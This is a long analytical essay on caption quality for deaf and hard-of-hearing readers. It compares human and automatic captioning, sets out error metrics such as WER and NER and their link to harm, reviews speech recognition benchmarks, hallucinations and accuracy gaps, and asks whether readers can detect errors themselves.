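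The shortage of captioners is a stronger objection, since a right to a human helps little if nobody is available. It applies less to telephone calls, where assistants usually repeat speech into software and don't need years of training on a stenographic keyboard. Callers can also share a pool of assistants. If 1,000 people are on the phone and 50 need help, the provider needs about 50 assistants plus some spare. Hearings and lectures are harder to staff, because a captioner has to stay for the whole event.

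A human captioner is a stranger who hears the conversation. Some patients would rather put up with mistakes than let a captioner hear their test results, and privacy was one of the FCC's reasons for allowing automatic captions. The Clear2Connect Coalition answered that automatic captions may not be private either, since companies might record calls to train their software or have staff listen to correct it. Federal rules forbid human captioners from disclosing what they hear or keeping records of it after the call. The privacy of automatic captions depends on what the provider and its suppliers do with the audio. A right to choose would let callers decide which risk to take, but only if companies tell them what happens to their calls.

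Human captions are also usually slower. In tests cited by the FCC, automatic captions started sooner, lagged less, and were generally about as accurate as human-assisted captions and often more accurate. Someone who switches to a human assistant may therefore wait longer for text that is no better, so she also needs to be able to switch back. For a planned call with a specialist, she can ask for an assistant from the start. If the hospital calls unexpectedly, she will probably have to start with the software and ask the caller to wait while an assistant joins.

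## Which measure of caption quality tracks harm to the reader

Someone who can switch between software and a human assistant decides which to use by looking at the text. A regulator has to decide on other people's behalf, and supporters of defined quality standards think it can use a score to do so. Advocates of equal access could also accept a score if it showed that deaf readers got the same information as hearing listeners. Researchers can test part of this by checking whether captions with better scores are less likely to mislead readers.

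### Counting wrong words

Word error rate (WER) is the usual measure for speech recognition. A scorer compares the caption with a correct transcript and calculates:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the caption replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words spoken. MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024), the report of the working group on captioned telephone calls, uses the sentence "I am not allergic to penicillin" as an example. Dropping any one of its six words gives a WER of 17%. Without "am" the sentence is still clear, but without "not" it could lead to a dangerous prescription.

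The FCC gives 70 errors in 7,000 words as an example of 99% accuracy, which is much the same as an error rate of 1%.

WER is easy to calculate, because software can count the errors once someone has made a correct transcript. Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026), in *OpenWER*, note that it remains the most common measure, even though it matches people's judgements only weakly, because no alternative has been widely adopted.

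Word error rate (WER) depends on the rules for counting errors. Kuhn and Zimmermann scored the same automatic transcripts in 52 languages with three software packages and got average WERs of 43.4%, 39.6% and 35.7%. The packages differed in how they treated features such as spelling variants and compound words ("setup" and "set up"). A law that capped WER at 5% would therefore also need to specify how to count errors. MITRE's rules count a telephone number as one error whether one digit is wrong or two. That is reasonable, since neither number will work, but the caller loses far more from a wrong number than from one wrong "the".

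### Weighting errors by their effect on meaning

The NER score tries to correct for this by making serious errors cost more:

NER = (N − E − R) / N × 100

N is again the number of words. E is the weighted total of edition errors, where the caption leaves out or changes information, and R is the weighted total of recognition errors, such as "flour" for "flower". A minor error counts as 0.25, a standard error as 0.5 and a serious error as 1. Perfect captions score 100, and evaluators generally treat 98 as good. The model's designers made it for re-speakers, who often shorten what they hear, so a paraphrase that keeps the meaning doesn't necessarily lower the score, whereas WER counts every changed word as an error.

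Canada's regulator first based its caption quality rule on WER. *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues, 2024) reports that caption providers resisted the rule and that live broadcasts could not meet its targets. The regulator withdrew it in 2016 and turned to a modified form of NER. Canadian evaluators now follow their own guidelines, hosted online by the GALMA Observatory, a media accessibility group at the University of Vigo in Spain.

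These national rulebooks make scores hard to compare between countries. Thompson and colleagues had certified evaluators score captions on American television with NER rules adapted to US captioning guidelines from 2008. The automatic captions averaged 94.3, and only 4 of 70 clips reached 98. In *Fit for What Purpose?*, Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen report an average of 98.56 for automatic captions in English. Different programmes and software may explain much of the gap, but the American evaluators also deducted many points for missing speaker labels and incorrect punctuation.

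### One missing "not" against four harmless slips

Suppose a doctor speaks 200 words to a patient, including an instruction not to take ibuprofen. Caption A's only error is dropping the "not". Caption B keeps the "not" but makes four harmless errors, such as "a" for "the".

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | One serious | Four minor |
| WER | 1 / 200 = 0.5% | 4 / 200 = 2% |
| NER | (200 − 1) / 200 × 100 = 99.5 | (200 − 4 × 0.25) / 200 × 100 = 99.5 |

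The dangerous caption's WER is a quarter of the safe one's, but the two have equal NER scores, both well above a threshold of 98. A 200-word caption could contain four serious errors and still score 98 on NER.

Giving serious errors more weight would help. If a serious error counted as 10 errors instead of 1, caption A would fall to 95 and caption B would stay at 99.5. But if the doctor spoke 2,000 words and caption A again omitted only the "not", its score would return to 99.5. The patient would be in just as much danger, because the 1,800 additional correct words would not restore the missing one.

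The weights are only part of the problem, because in a long enough conversation a rare serious error will barely change any score that divides errors by the number of words. A regulator could require a count of serious errors alongside the average. Caption A would have one and caption B none, however long the appointment lasted. Someone would still have to decide which errors are serious, which takes more work than counting words.

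### How deaf and hard-of-hearing readers rated captions

Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions*, designed a measure for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers called Automated-Caption Evaluation (ACE). They drew on research suggesting that many deaf readers concentrate on the key words in a sentence and skip the ones they can predict. ACE gives each error an impact score, with 65% of the weight on how hard the correct word is to guess from its context and 35% on how far the error departs from the correct word in meaning. A sentence's score depends mainly on its worst error, so the correct words around a bad mistake do little to offset it.

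In a test of ACE, 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people saw 45 pairs of captions containing real speech recognition errors and rated each caption on a ten-step scale from useless to useful. Both captions in a pair had the same WER, but one had a much worse ACE score. In one pair, for example, one caption turned "lead recruiter" into "relief worker" and "teams" into "chains", while the other mostly dropped small words like "we" and "of". The ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with ACE and 0.11 with WER, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

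This comparison was not a fair test of WER. Kafle and Huenerfauth had chosen captions with a WER between 25% and 30%, so WER hardly varied and could not have tracked the ratings closely. Participants also saw the correct sentence at the top of the screen, which made it easier to judge how much damage an error did, but real caption readers have no correct sentence to check against.

ACE also handles dropped words poorly. In the 2017 version, the meaning part of the score for a missing word is 0.05 per letter. Dropping "not" scores 0.15 and dropping "ibuprofen" scores 0.45, although a reader is more likely to notice that a drug name is missing. The guessability part may compensate, since a reader often can't predict whether a doctor will say "not". A later version, ACE2, uses a neural network to estimate which words matter. But researchers score a whole transcript by averaging the scores of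 its sentences, so a serious error can still have little effect on the score of a long conversation.

Two later studies from Gallaudet University, which mainly serves deaf students, used clips from live television, where WER varied naturally. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues showed clips to 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers and 17 hearing ones. Thompson and colleagues collected 4,832 ratings from 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing. They compared the broadcast captions, most of which were probably human-made, with automatic captions for the same 70 clips. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with viewers' quality ratings when the captions were in time with the sound.

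| Captions | WER | ACE2 | NER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, appearing in blocks (Arroyo Chavez and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.63 | Not tested |
| Broadcast, scrolling (Arroyo Chavez and colleagues) | 0.44 | 0.53 | Not tested |
| Broadcast (Thompson and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Automatic (Thompson and colleagues) | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The bigger study did not reproduce ACE's large 2017 advantage. WER did as well as the more elaborate measures on broadcast captions, and all three measures did much worse on automatic captions. The correlation of 0.39 between WER and viewers' ratings of the automatic captions means that WER accounts for only about 15% of the variation in those ratings.

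The correlation between WER and ratings may have fallen partly because WER varied less among the automatic captions than among the broadcast ones, which would weaken any correlation. But NER's correlation with ratings also fell, even though NER scores varied slightly more among the automatic captions.

This matters to a regulator that wants one test for software and human captioners. The automatic captions in the study had an average WER of 17%, half the 34% of the broadcast captions, yet viewers rated the two almost equally, at 5.2 and 5.1 out of 7. A station that switched to software could therefore report that it had halved its word error rate, even if its viewers hardly noticed an improvement. NER had a smaller bias in the opposite direction, making the automatic captions look slightly worse than the broadcast ones.

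Viewers' ratings are also an imperfect measure of harm, since viewers may give full marks to a false caption that reads well. In a pilot with 22 viewers, Arroyo Chavez and colleagues included four clips with professional captions that they treated as fully accurate. For two of these clips, half the viewers said they had noticed errors. In both Gallaudet studies, people reported how much they had understood but did not take a quiz to check it.

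An earlier experiment tested comprehension. Thirty deaf and hard-of-hearing people read passages containing speech recognition errors and answered questions about them. Each question depended on a single sentence, so the researchers could see which errors led to wrong answers. This is much closer to measuring harm than a rating is. Kafle and Huenerfauth used the results to set the 65% and 35% weights in ACE, but the later test of ACE against WER relied on ratings.

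### Judging the damage directly

Experts can also judge how an error would affect someone who relied on the text. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, gave two clinicians 298 remarks by patients, each with a faulty automatic transcription. The clinicians judged whether reading the transcription alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, which put them in much the same position as someone who depends on captions. They labelled each error as having no, minimal or significant impact.

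WER did a poor job of separating the harmless errors from the dangerous ones. Changing "there is some extra bleeding" to "there isn't some extra bleeding" barely affects WER, though it could hide a complication after surgery. Measures that use language models to compare meaning did somewhat better, but none was reliable.

The clinicians gave the same label 79% of the time before they met to settle their differences. Most of their disagreements were about whether an error had no impact or a minimal one. A separate count of serious errors may therefore be more reliable than a score that depends on grading every small error.

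Ellis and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, do the labelling. They refined its instructions automatically, with the largest penalty for calling a dangerous error harmless. On 50 new examples, the model matched the label the clinicians had agreed on 90% of the time, while the two clinicians' original labels matched it 94% and 80% of the time. This suggests that software could soon do much of the judging that makes weighted scores expensive.

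The evidence does not yet justify relying on it for captions. Every example contained an error, and on average about half the words were wrong. Finding one missing "not" in an otherwise perfect transcript of a long appointment is a different task. The study also covered what patients said to clinicians, but a deaf patient needs to read what the clinician says, and may lack the medical knowledge to recognise an implausible sentence. Several of the researchers work for Ufonia, a company whose automated calls to patients supplied half the conversations.

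Other researchers are automating NER. *The use of artificial intelligence in the assessment of live subtitling quality* (Romero-Fresco, Alonso Amigo and Alonso Bacigalupe, 2024) describes a tool called NER Buddy that several international broadcasters were trying out. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which language models agreed substantially with human NER evaluators. But a model that reproduces NER scores perfectly will also reproduce the tie between captions A and B, so automation makes NER less work to use but no better as a guide to harm.

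### Delay, speaker labels and sounds

Delay affected viewers more than the difference in word errors did. When Thompson and colleagues restored the original broadcast delay, which averaged about 8.5 seconds, the rating for broadcast captions fell from 5.1 to 3.7. A two-second delay lowered the rating for automatic captions from 5.2 to 4.8. Viewers also said they understood less when the captions were late. WER, ACE2 and NER do not measure delay.

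Hard-of-hearing viewers minded the delay most, rating the delayed broadcast captions about two points lower. Many of them were probably also listening, and late text clashes with the sound. One viewer preferred "incomplete captions in sync" to better ones that lagged. That may be sensible for a talk show, but a patient could reasonably wait three seconds to be sure of seeing the word "not".

Scorers usually remove speaker labels, sound descriptions and punctuation before they calculate WER, so a caption that doesn't mention a smoke alarm sounding gets the same WER as one that does. A system with a low WER can also punctuate badly. In a small test that Kuhn and Zimmermann ran on ten speech recognition systems in December 2024, Speechmatics had the lowest WER, at 8.8%, but a punctuation error rate of 21.1%. Amazon's system had a WER of 11.1% and a punctuation error rate of 11.5%. A clinic that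 chose by WER alone would have got nearly twice as many punctuation errors as with Amazon's system, and some of them could change the meaning of an instruction.

Surprisingly, NER matched viewers' ratings no better than WER did, even though it includes speaker labels, sounds and punctuation. This doesn't show that labels are unimportant, because television viewers can often see who is talking. Some viewers in the study by Arroyo Chavez and colleagues still found it hard to keep looking up from the captions to check. People on a conference call without video can't see who is talking at all.

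### What the MITRE working group recommended

The MITRE working group brought together disability organisations, captioned telephone companies and researchers. It met every two weeks from February 2023 and made six recommendations to the FCC the following year:

1. Start work on formal caption quality standards through an accredited standards organisation, with deaf and hard-of-hearing users taking part.
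2. Keep refining the metrics, because no single measure suits every user and today's captions may not be good enough to make calls functionally equivalent.
3. Adopt an open and repeatable way of testing, with recordings that reflect the range of real calls.
4. Use those tests to measure WER and delay, and survey which services provide punctuation, formatting and non-speech information.
5. Share research plans and results.
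6. Do more research to find thresholds that apply equally to software and human assistants.

The members agreed unanimously on four of these but could not agree on how to share research. The fourth recommendation had strong support, though it exposed a dispute about WER. The Global Alliance of Speech-to-Text Captioning opposed using WER alone to judge accuracy, pointing out that leaving out "not" could be catastrophic. Eight members approved the Alliance's statement, including representatives of the National Association of the Deaf and two captioning companies.

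The group called WER imperfect and proposed using it only until a better measure was available. It also described a more promising scheme called VIME, which sorts errors into four types. Visible errors confuse the reader. Invisible errors, like the missing "not", change the meaning but leave a sentence that looks right. Minor errors do little harm. Essential errors are believable mistakes in details such as a time, a measurement or a phone number. VIME doesn't assign weights to these types, but a regulator could report the number of invisible and essential errors per thousand words alongside the WER.

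The group said a replacement for WER should match human perception more closely, give the same result on repeated tests, work across topics and captioning systems, and be affordable for hundreds of samples. The first requirement is a problem for invisible errors. Readers don't notice them, so a measure could predict users' ratings perfectly and still miss the errors most likely to hurt them.

The group recommended measuring delay on at least 20 words per call, from the end of each spoken word to its appearance on screen. It had no comparable measure for sounds or speaker labels, so its survey would show which services offer them but not how often they are correct. The group admitted that it had not surveyed a large sample of users, which it called "a significant weakness".

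Since then, progress has come mostly from researchers. Thompson and colleagues, one of whom sat on the working group, were the first to compare NER with viewers' ratings. They found that none of the three measures treated software and human captions equally. But they studied television, and the working group had warned that telephone calls are different because callers must answer promptly and can ask the other person to repeat something. No formal standard for telephone captions appears to have followed as of early December 2026.

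### A study that could settle the choice

A comprehension test that compares the measures on the same captions would supply the missing evidence. Researchers could record staged medical appointments, calls to banks and emergency announcements, then have several speech recognition systems and human captioners caption them. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people would read the captions without sound and say what they would do next, such as which tablets they would take. Before the test, clinicians and other experts would mark which wrong answers could cause harm. Hearing people would listen to the same recordings, because advocates of equal access need to know how often hearing people also misunderstand doctors.

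Serious errors are rare in good captions, so the researchers would have to add some. They could make pairs like captions A and B, with a reversed instruction in one and harmless slips in the other, and explain the errors to participants afterwards. They would also need to vary the delay, and to repeat part of the test as a live conversation because a reader who can ask questions may recover from a confusing caption but not from a believable false one.

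The best measure would be the one that most accurately predicted readers' harmful wrong answers on new recordings, and did so equally well for software and human captions. Candidates include WER, NER, ACE2, a language model's rating and a plain count of serious errors. If one were clearly better than the rest, supporters of defined standards would have a number worth putting into a rule. If none were, a regulator could still require comprehension tests of the captions themselves, but would have little basis for letting a company use a good score as proof that a particular patient had understood her doctor.

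## How accurate automatic captions are, and for whom they fail

Caption scores can still show whether the software is improving, and measured by word error rate (WER), it has improved a great deal. On one public test, the best system now gets fewer than two words in 100 wrong. There would be little need for human captioners if software did that well for every speaker in every room, but such tests mostly use people who speak clearly and one at a time. Captions get much worse when several people talk at once.

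### The best results, and what the tests contain

Audiobooks are among the easiest tests for speech recognition. LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook recordings, has a clean half and a harder, noisier half. *Apple's New Speech API vs Whisper* (2026), a test by Inscribe, which makes a transcription app, found word error rates of 2.12% on the clean half and 4.56% on the noisier half for the speech recogniser Apple now builds into its devices. Apple's previous recogniser scored 9.02% and 16.25%, so people whose apps still use it get about four times as many errors.

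Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a broader test. In September 2026 the Chinese company StepFun took first place for recorded speech with a WER of 1.7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). Microsoft led for live speech in October with a WER of 2.5%, and its final text was ready 0.13 seconds after the speaker stopped, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming claims the top speech-to-text accuracy spot* (2026).

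Half of the live test in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* consists of people talking to voice assistants, a quarter of speeches in the European Parliament, and a quarter of companies' earnings calls. People probably speak more clearly to a machine than to each other, and the test includes no live television, classrooms or family conversations.

A second ranking, *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), covers more kinds of speech. It compares 86 systems, with results up to 27 March 2026. Its short English clips come from sources such as meetings, podcasts, TED talks and audiobooks, and its longer recordings come from interviews, earnings calls and TED talks. The lowest average WER was 5.42% on the short clips and 7.32% on the longer recordings.

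The same software can score very differently on these tests. The table shows scores for Scribe v2, a commercial system from ElevenLabs, and Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's free model. The figures in the first row come from The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*.

| Test | Scribe v2 | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, early 2026 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
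| Open ASR Leaderboard, clips under 30 seconds | 5.83% | 7.44% |
| Open ASR Leaderboard, longer recordings | 7.32% | 11.2% |

Scribe v2's error rate is more than three times as high in the last row as in the first. Harder recordings may explain some of the difference, and so may mistakes in the reference transcripts, which count against software that got the words right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) mentions that the company cleaned up some of these transcripts.

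The Open ASR Leaderboard ignores punctuation, capital letters and fillers such as "um". Meetings are only one of the eight sets in its average for short clips, and it uses three hours of TED talks to represent lectures, though most lecturers rehearse less than TED speakers do. It has no set devoted to noisy rooms. SpaceXAI, which sells speech recognition, says in *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026) that most models do well with one speaker and clean sound but have more trouble with bad phone lines, competing voices and local accents, which gives some idea of what the leaderboard leaves out.

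Live captioning is also harder than transcribing a recording, because the software has to choose words before it has heard the rest of the sentence. In a test reported in EconoTimes' *Researchers Report 5.76% Error Score for Confucius4-R2T2* (2026), the model Qwen3-ASR-1.7B received speech in pieces of about a sixth of a second and had an error score of 21.01% across 13 English and Chinese test sets. A version that researchers had adapted for live use scored 5.76%. On the leaderboard's short English clips, the unadapted model's WER was also 5.76%. A company that picks a model for its score on recordings could therefore end up with poor live captions.

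### Live television and human captioners

Thompson and colleagues recorded 70 television clips in 2024 and had AppTek, a company that supplies US broadcasters, caption them automatically. The table averages their results for individual clips by type of programme. The NER score weights errors by their effect on meaning, and a score of 98 is considered good.

| Programme | Automatic WER | Broadcast WER | Automatic NER | Broadcast NER |
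|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 9.8% | 44.6% | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| News | 11.0% | 15.2% | 96.5 | 98.0 |
| Talk shows | 14.1% | 38.0% | 94.5 | 94.7 |
| Sports | 21.5% | 41.2% | 94.2 | 93.6 |
| Competitions and game shows | 29.9% | 27.1% | 90.2 | 96.0 |

On financial programmes, the software did better by both measures than the broadcast captions, which often left out whole stretches of speech. On competitions and game shows, the software's NER score was almost six points lower. Its WER ranged from 2.2% on one talk show to 71.2% on one competition.

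Only the broadcasters know how they made each caption, which limits this as a comparison of software with people. Romero-Fresco and Fresno's *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* reports an earlier test in which the source of the captions was known. In 2020, stenographers, re-speakers and two speech recognition systems captioned the same three ten-minute clips. The stenographers averaged 99.1 on NER, the re-speakers 98.6 and the software 96.3. The stenographers made five errors a minute, the re-speakers seven and the software about 22.

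Human captioners also make errors. When re-speakers captioned eight British television clips for a 2018 test, their accuracy scores averaged only 97, and two of the sports clips scored below 94. Live captioning by a trained person, known as CART, is less accurate for a deaf student reading along in class than the 98% often quoted for it. *Social, Environmental, and Technical* (2021) notes that this figure includes corrections made after the event.

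Automatic captioning software has come much closer to human accuracy since 2020. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen tested Lexi, which produces about 80% of the live captions from the company AI-Media, on the clips that examiners use to certify human captioners. Lexi averaged 98.56 in English, slightly below the averages of 98.9 to 99.4 for human captioners in recent North American studies. But those human scores came from other programmes, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A fair comparison would have several captioners and several current systems caption the same difficult conversations.

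Some of the improvement comes from how broadcasters use the software. Two Canadian broadcasters that used automatic captions averaged just under the required score of 98 in 2019–20. They added local names to the software's dictionary, and one also checked its sound feeds and loaded newsroom scripts in advance. The next year, 52 of their 55 samples reached 98. The broadcasters chose the samples themselves, which may have raised the scores. Even so, the results are encouraging for supporters of defined quality standards, because the companies learned from Canada's compulsory monthly scores that their captions needed improvement.

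### Complaints about the Super Bowl and the inauguration

In early 2021, disability organisations told the FCC that live captions were getting worse as automatic speech recognition (ASR) replaced human captioners. One of them, TDI, gave that year's presidential inauguration and Super Bowl as examples. Arlen's *Keeping Closed Captioning Ahead Of the Curve* quotes the groups as saying that viewers of different networks saw "varying levels of quality". According to TV Technology's *Audio, Visually Impaired Pitch FCC on Expanding Audio Description to Streaming*, they asked for guidance on ASR and for quality metrics, as in the 2019 petition.

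These complaints are good evidence that viewers had trouble, but they don't include an error rate or show which of the bad captions came from software. Romero-Fresco and Fresno scored ten minutes of Super Bowl captions for a 2021 test. The televised captions averaged 99.6, which is excellent, while software that the researchers tested on the same clips averaged 95.4. The clips may come from a different year's game, and such a short sample doesn't rule out bad captions elsewhere. But the result supports the groups' concern about what would happen if a network replaced its best captioners with the software of the time.

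More recent complaints are just as hard to interpret. *Captioning Missing or Inaccurate* (Liversidge, 2026), an update to a petition for sign language at the Super Bowl, relays a deaf viewer's count that only ten commercials had captions in the first half. The count is specific and checkable, but it concerns missing captions on advertisements, so it is not evidence of how well software recognises speech.

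Measurements support the complaint that live captions in general are often poor. In a pilot study by Arroyo Chavez and colleagues, viewers gave live television captions an average of 3.09 out of 7, compared with 5.28 for professional captions with 99% accuracy. Thompson and colleagues scored 70 broadcast captions, and only 11 reached 98 on NER. There is much less evidence that software is mainly to blame, since human captioners probably produced most of those 70.

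### Text that nobody said

Unlike a misheard word, which usually has some connection to the sound, a hallucination has none. Whisper is the best-studied system that hallucinates. It builds a transcript piece by piece, using both the audio and the text it has already written. If the audio contains little speech, Whisper can keep generating text based on what it has already written, sometimes repeating the same phrase.

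Background noise, silence and music can all trigger invented text. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested how the type and length of a sound affect the output, and compiled a list of the text Whisper most often invents so that software could filter it out. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) gives repeated acknowledgements, applause markers and phrases that resemble subtitles as typical examples.

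An ordinary accuracy test can miss captions that appear when nobody is speaking. Word error rate (WER) divides the number of errors by the number of words spoken, so it can't be calculated for audio without speech. Developers have to test silence and noise separately and count how often the software produces any text.

*Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues summarised in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), ran more than 13,000 speech clips through Whisper and checked the transcripts for hallucinations. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these hallucinations, 38% were harmful because they added violence, made false associations or implied a false authority.

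Whisper hallucinated more often for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia. Pauses could also cause errors when a deaf patient's doctor stops talking to read a chart. The captions could show a sentence during the silence, and the patient couldn't hear that the doctor had said nothing.

Hallucination rates are much higher on audio with no speech, and they depend heavily on the test. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the clips in one study that *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* cites. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.88% for the same model on a different set. Most of a conversation is speech, so these figures don't measure how much of a normal transcript Whisper invents.

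Newer systems from other developers have the same problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of noise recordings, and FunASR for 29.3%. The paper's own method cut the rate to 4.5%, but its developers chose the recordings and had an interest in showing a large improvement.

Developers have found several ways to reduce hallucination. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal signals while it was running, which lowered its hallucination rate from 86.88% to 27.33% and made it only slightly less accurate on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy. A simpler approach is to run a speech detector first, as Warner Bros. Discovery's CAST does. Brown University, which runs a transcription service for its researchers, says this "significantly reduces" hallucination in its experience. People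 who rely on captions can't easily find out whether their video-call company has done any of this.

### Who gets the worst captions

Several people talking quickly can reduce caption accuracy more than difficult vocabulary does. In Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen's Spanish test, Lexi reached the threshold of 98 on a university lecture about quantum computing but not on an interview with a former footballer or a comedy podcast. In English, it scored 97.37 on a podcast with four internet celebrities, and counting wrong speaker labels lowered that to 95.3. For a primary school science lesson, counting the labels lowered the score from 99.01 to 97.9, just below the threshold.

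Researchers have suggested giving captioning software a separate audio track for each speaker. This should be practical on a video call where everyone has their own microphone, but it won't help a deaf employee who joins from home while six colleagues share one microphone in a meeting room.

Names and numbers are another weak point. Thompson and colleagues found that the automatic captions had particular difficulty with names that are uncommon in English, and also turned "TikTok" into "tick tock". *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 exact values, such as phone numbers and file names. Whisper large-v3 and a model from NVIDIA both had a WER of about 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values, compared with 78.81% for NVIDIA's model.

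Speakers of less widely used languages have the least evidence about how accurate captions will be for them. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) reports an average word error rate of 5.2% across 60 languages. That figure comes from FLEURS, a test in which people read sentences from Wikipedia aloud, which is much easier to transcribe than conversation. The average also doesn't show which languages had high error rates. The Open ASR Leaderboard ranks systems in only five languages besides English, all of them major European ones. One model on the leaderboard accepts more than 1,600 languages, but that doesn't mean its captions are usable in all of them. Many people also switch between languages within a sentence, and a reading test doesn't measure how well systems handle this.

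The leaderboard has no test set devoted to children, deaf speakers or people with speech impairments. When deaf colleagues who use speech meet, each relies on captions of what the others say, and the software may have been trained on little speech like theirs. The software may be adaptable to individuals. Thompson and colleagues cite EvolveCaptions, a system that makes fewer errors by learning from each user during a conversation. Part of the difficulty with children is knowing what they are trying to say. *Social, Environmental, and Technical* gives the example of a child attempting a new word, which a human captioner can work out from the context.

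The best-known study on dialect, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020), tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large for identical phrases, so differences in grammar and vocabulary could not explain it. The systems were worse at recognising Black speakers' pronunciation.

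Those systems are long out of date, and today's software almost certainly makes fewer errors for Black speakers than they did. Whether the gap has closed is less clear. The 2020 study took its recordings of Black speakers from CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African Americans. CORAAL is now one of the four sets of longer recordings in the Open ASR Leaderboard, whose headline figure averages it with TED talks and two sets of earnings calls.

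This average could improve a lot without any benefit to the speakers in CORAAL. Suppose an old system has a WER of 8% on each of the other three sets and 20.8% on CORAAL, for an average of 11.2%, the same as Whisper large-v3's. A new system cuts the 8% to 2.8% but still has a WER of 20.8% on CORAAL. Its average is 7.3%, about the same as Scribe v2's. The real improvement was probably more evenly shared, and the online leaderboard lists the CORAAL results separately. But those results can't show whether the gap between Black and white speakers has closed, because the other sets contain prepared talks and business calls. To measure that gap, researchers would need to test today's systems on comparable interviews with both groups, as the 2020 study did with earlier systems.

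Improvements in automatic speech recognition have weakened the case for human captioners more for clearly spoken lectures than for a deaf woman's calls with a relative whose speech was affected by a stroke. She could learn more about how well automatic captions would work on those calls by testing them on her relative's voice for ten minutes than by reading any published ranking of speech recognition systems.

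## Whether disabled users can detect the errors themselves

A deaf woman can test captions on a relative's voice by having the relative read aloud from a printed page and comparing the captions with the page. On an ordinary call, she has nothing to compare them with. Imperfect captions do less harm if readers can tell which parts to ignore, so the case for flexible duties depends partly on how well readers can spot errors without a text to check against. Advocates of stricter duties think that readers often can't tell which parts are wrong.

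### Garbled captions and believable ones

Whether readers can cope with a caption error depends on whether it is visible or invisible, in the MITRE working group's terms. If a doctor says "Don't take it with ibuprofen" and the caption reads "Don't take it with eye beau pro fen", the patient can see that something is wrong and ask. If the caption reads "Take it with ibuprofen", she has no reason to ask.

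Readers who can't hear the speech have to judge a caption by its context, such as the earlier conversation, the speaker's expression and their own knowledge of the subject. A deaf pharmacist might well notice the wrong advice about ibuprofen. Most patients are less likely to notice it, because they are asking the doctor about tablets they know less about.

Deaf readers often become skilled at using context. Berke and Huenerfauth quote a participant in an earlier study who called knowing the context and searching for keywords "essential steps" in understanding. These strategies help with garbled text, but they can also hide a reversed instruction, because the keywords in the doctor's sentence, "take" and "ibuprofen", are the same with or without the "don't".

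Some caption users can also check the text against what they hear. In the television survey by Thompson and colleagues, 57% of participants used sound along with captions, and 27.8% always had the sound on. Hard-of-hearing people were underrepresented, so the share of all caption users who use sound may be higher. But what they hear may be too unreliable to check the captions against. One viewer described giving up on late captions and concentrating on the sound, "which we know is not reliable".

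Viewers in the same survey rated their understanding of synchronized automatic captions at 5.7 out of 7 on average, but viewers who believed a false caption would also have said they understood it.

Better software makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them may be believable. Suppose an old system made 50 errors in a patient's appointment, five of them believable, and a new one makes eight, four of them believable. The patient is better off with the new system, but she has less reason to be suspicious because the text nearly always looks right.

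### Marking the words the software is unsure about

Speech recognition software can give each word a confidence score, which estimates how likely the word is to be correct. Captions could show this to the reader, for example by underlining doubtful words.

*Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition* (Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth, 2017) tested captions that mark words that the software may have got wrong, using videos of simulated one-on-one business meetings. In a pilot, 21 deaf and hard-of-hearing people compared 12 styles of marking. Another 107 then compared ordinary captions with captions that marked these words with italics, underlining or bold yellow text. Participants initially liked the idea of marking, but after trying it, 86.4% ranked the unmarked captions highest.

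Participants most often complained that the markings were distracting. Someone in a meeting already has to divide her attention between the captions and the other person's face, and the markings gave her a third thing to watch. They also made participants think the captions were less accurate, although the error rate was the same in every version. But some participants said the markings made them more aware of errors.

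The captions in this experiment had an average word error rate of 23.2%, so participants probably saw markings in most sentences. Readers might find an occasional underline in today's more accurate captions easier to tolerate.

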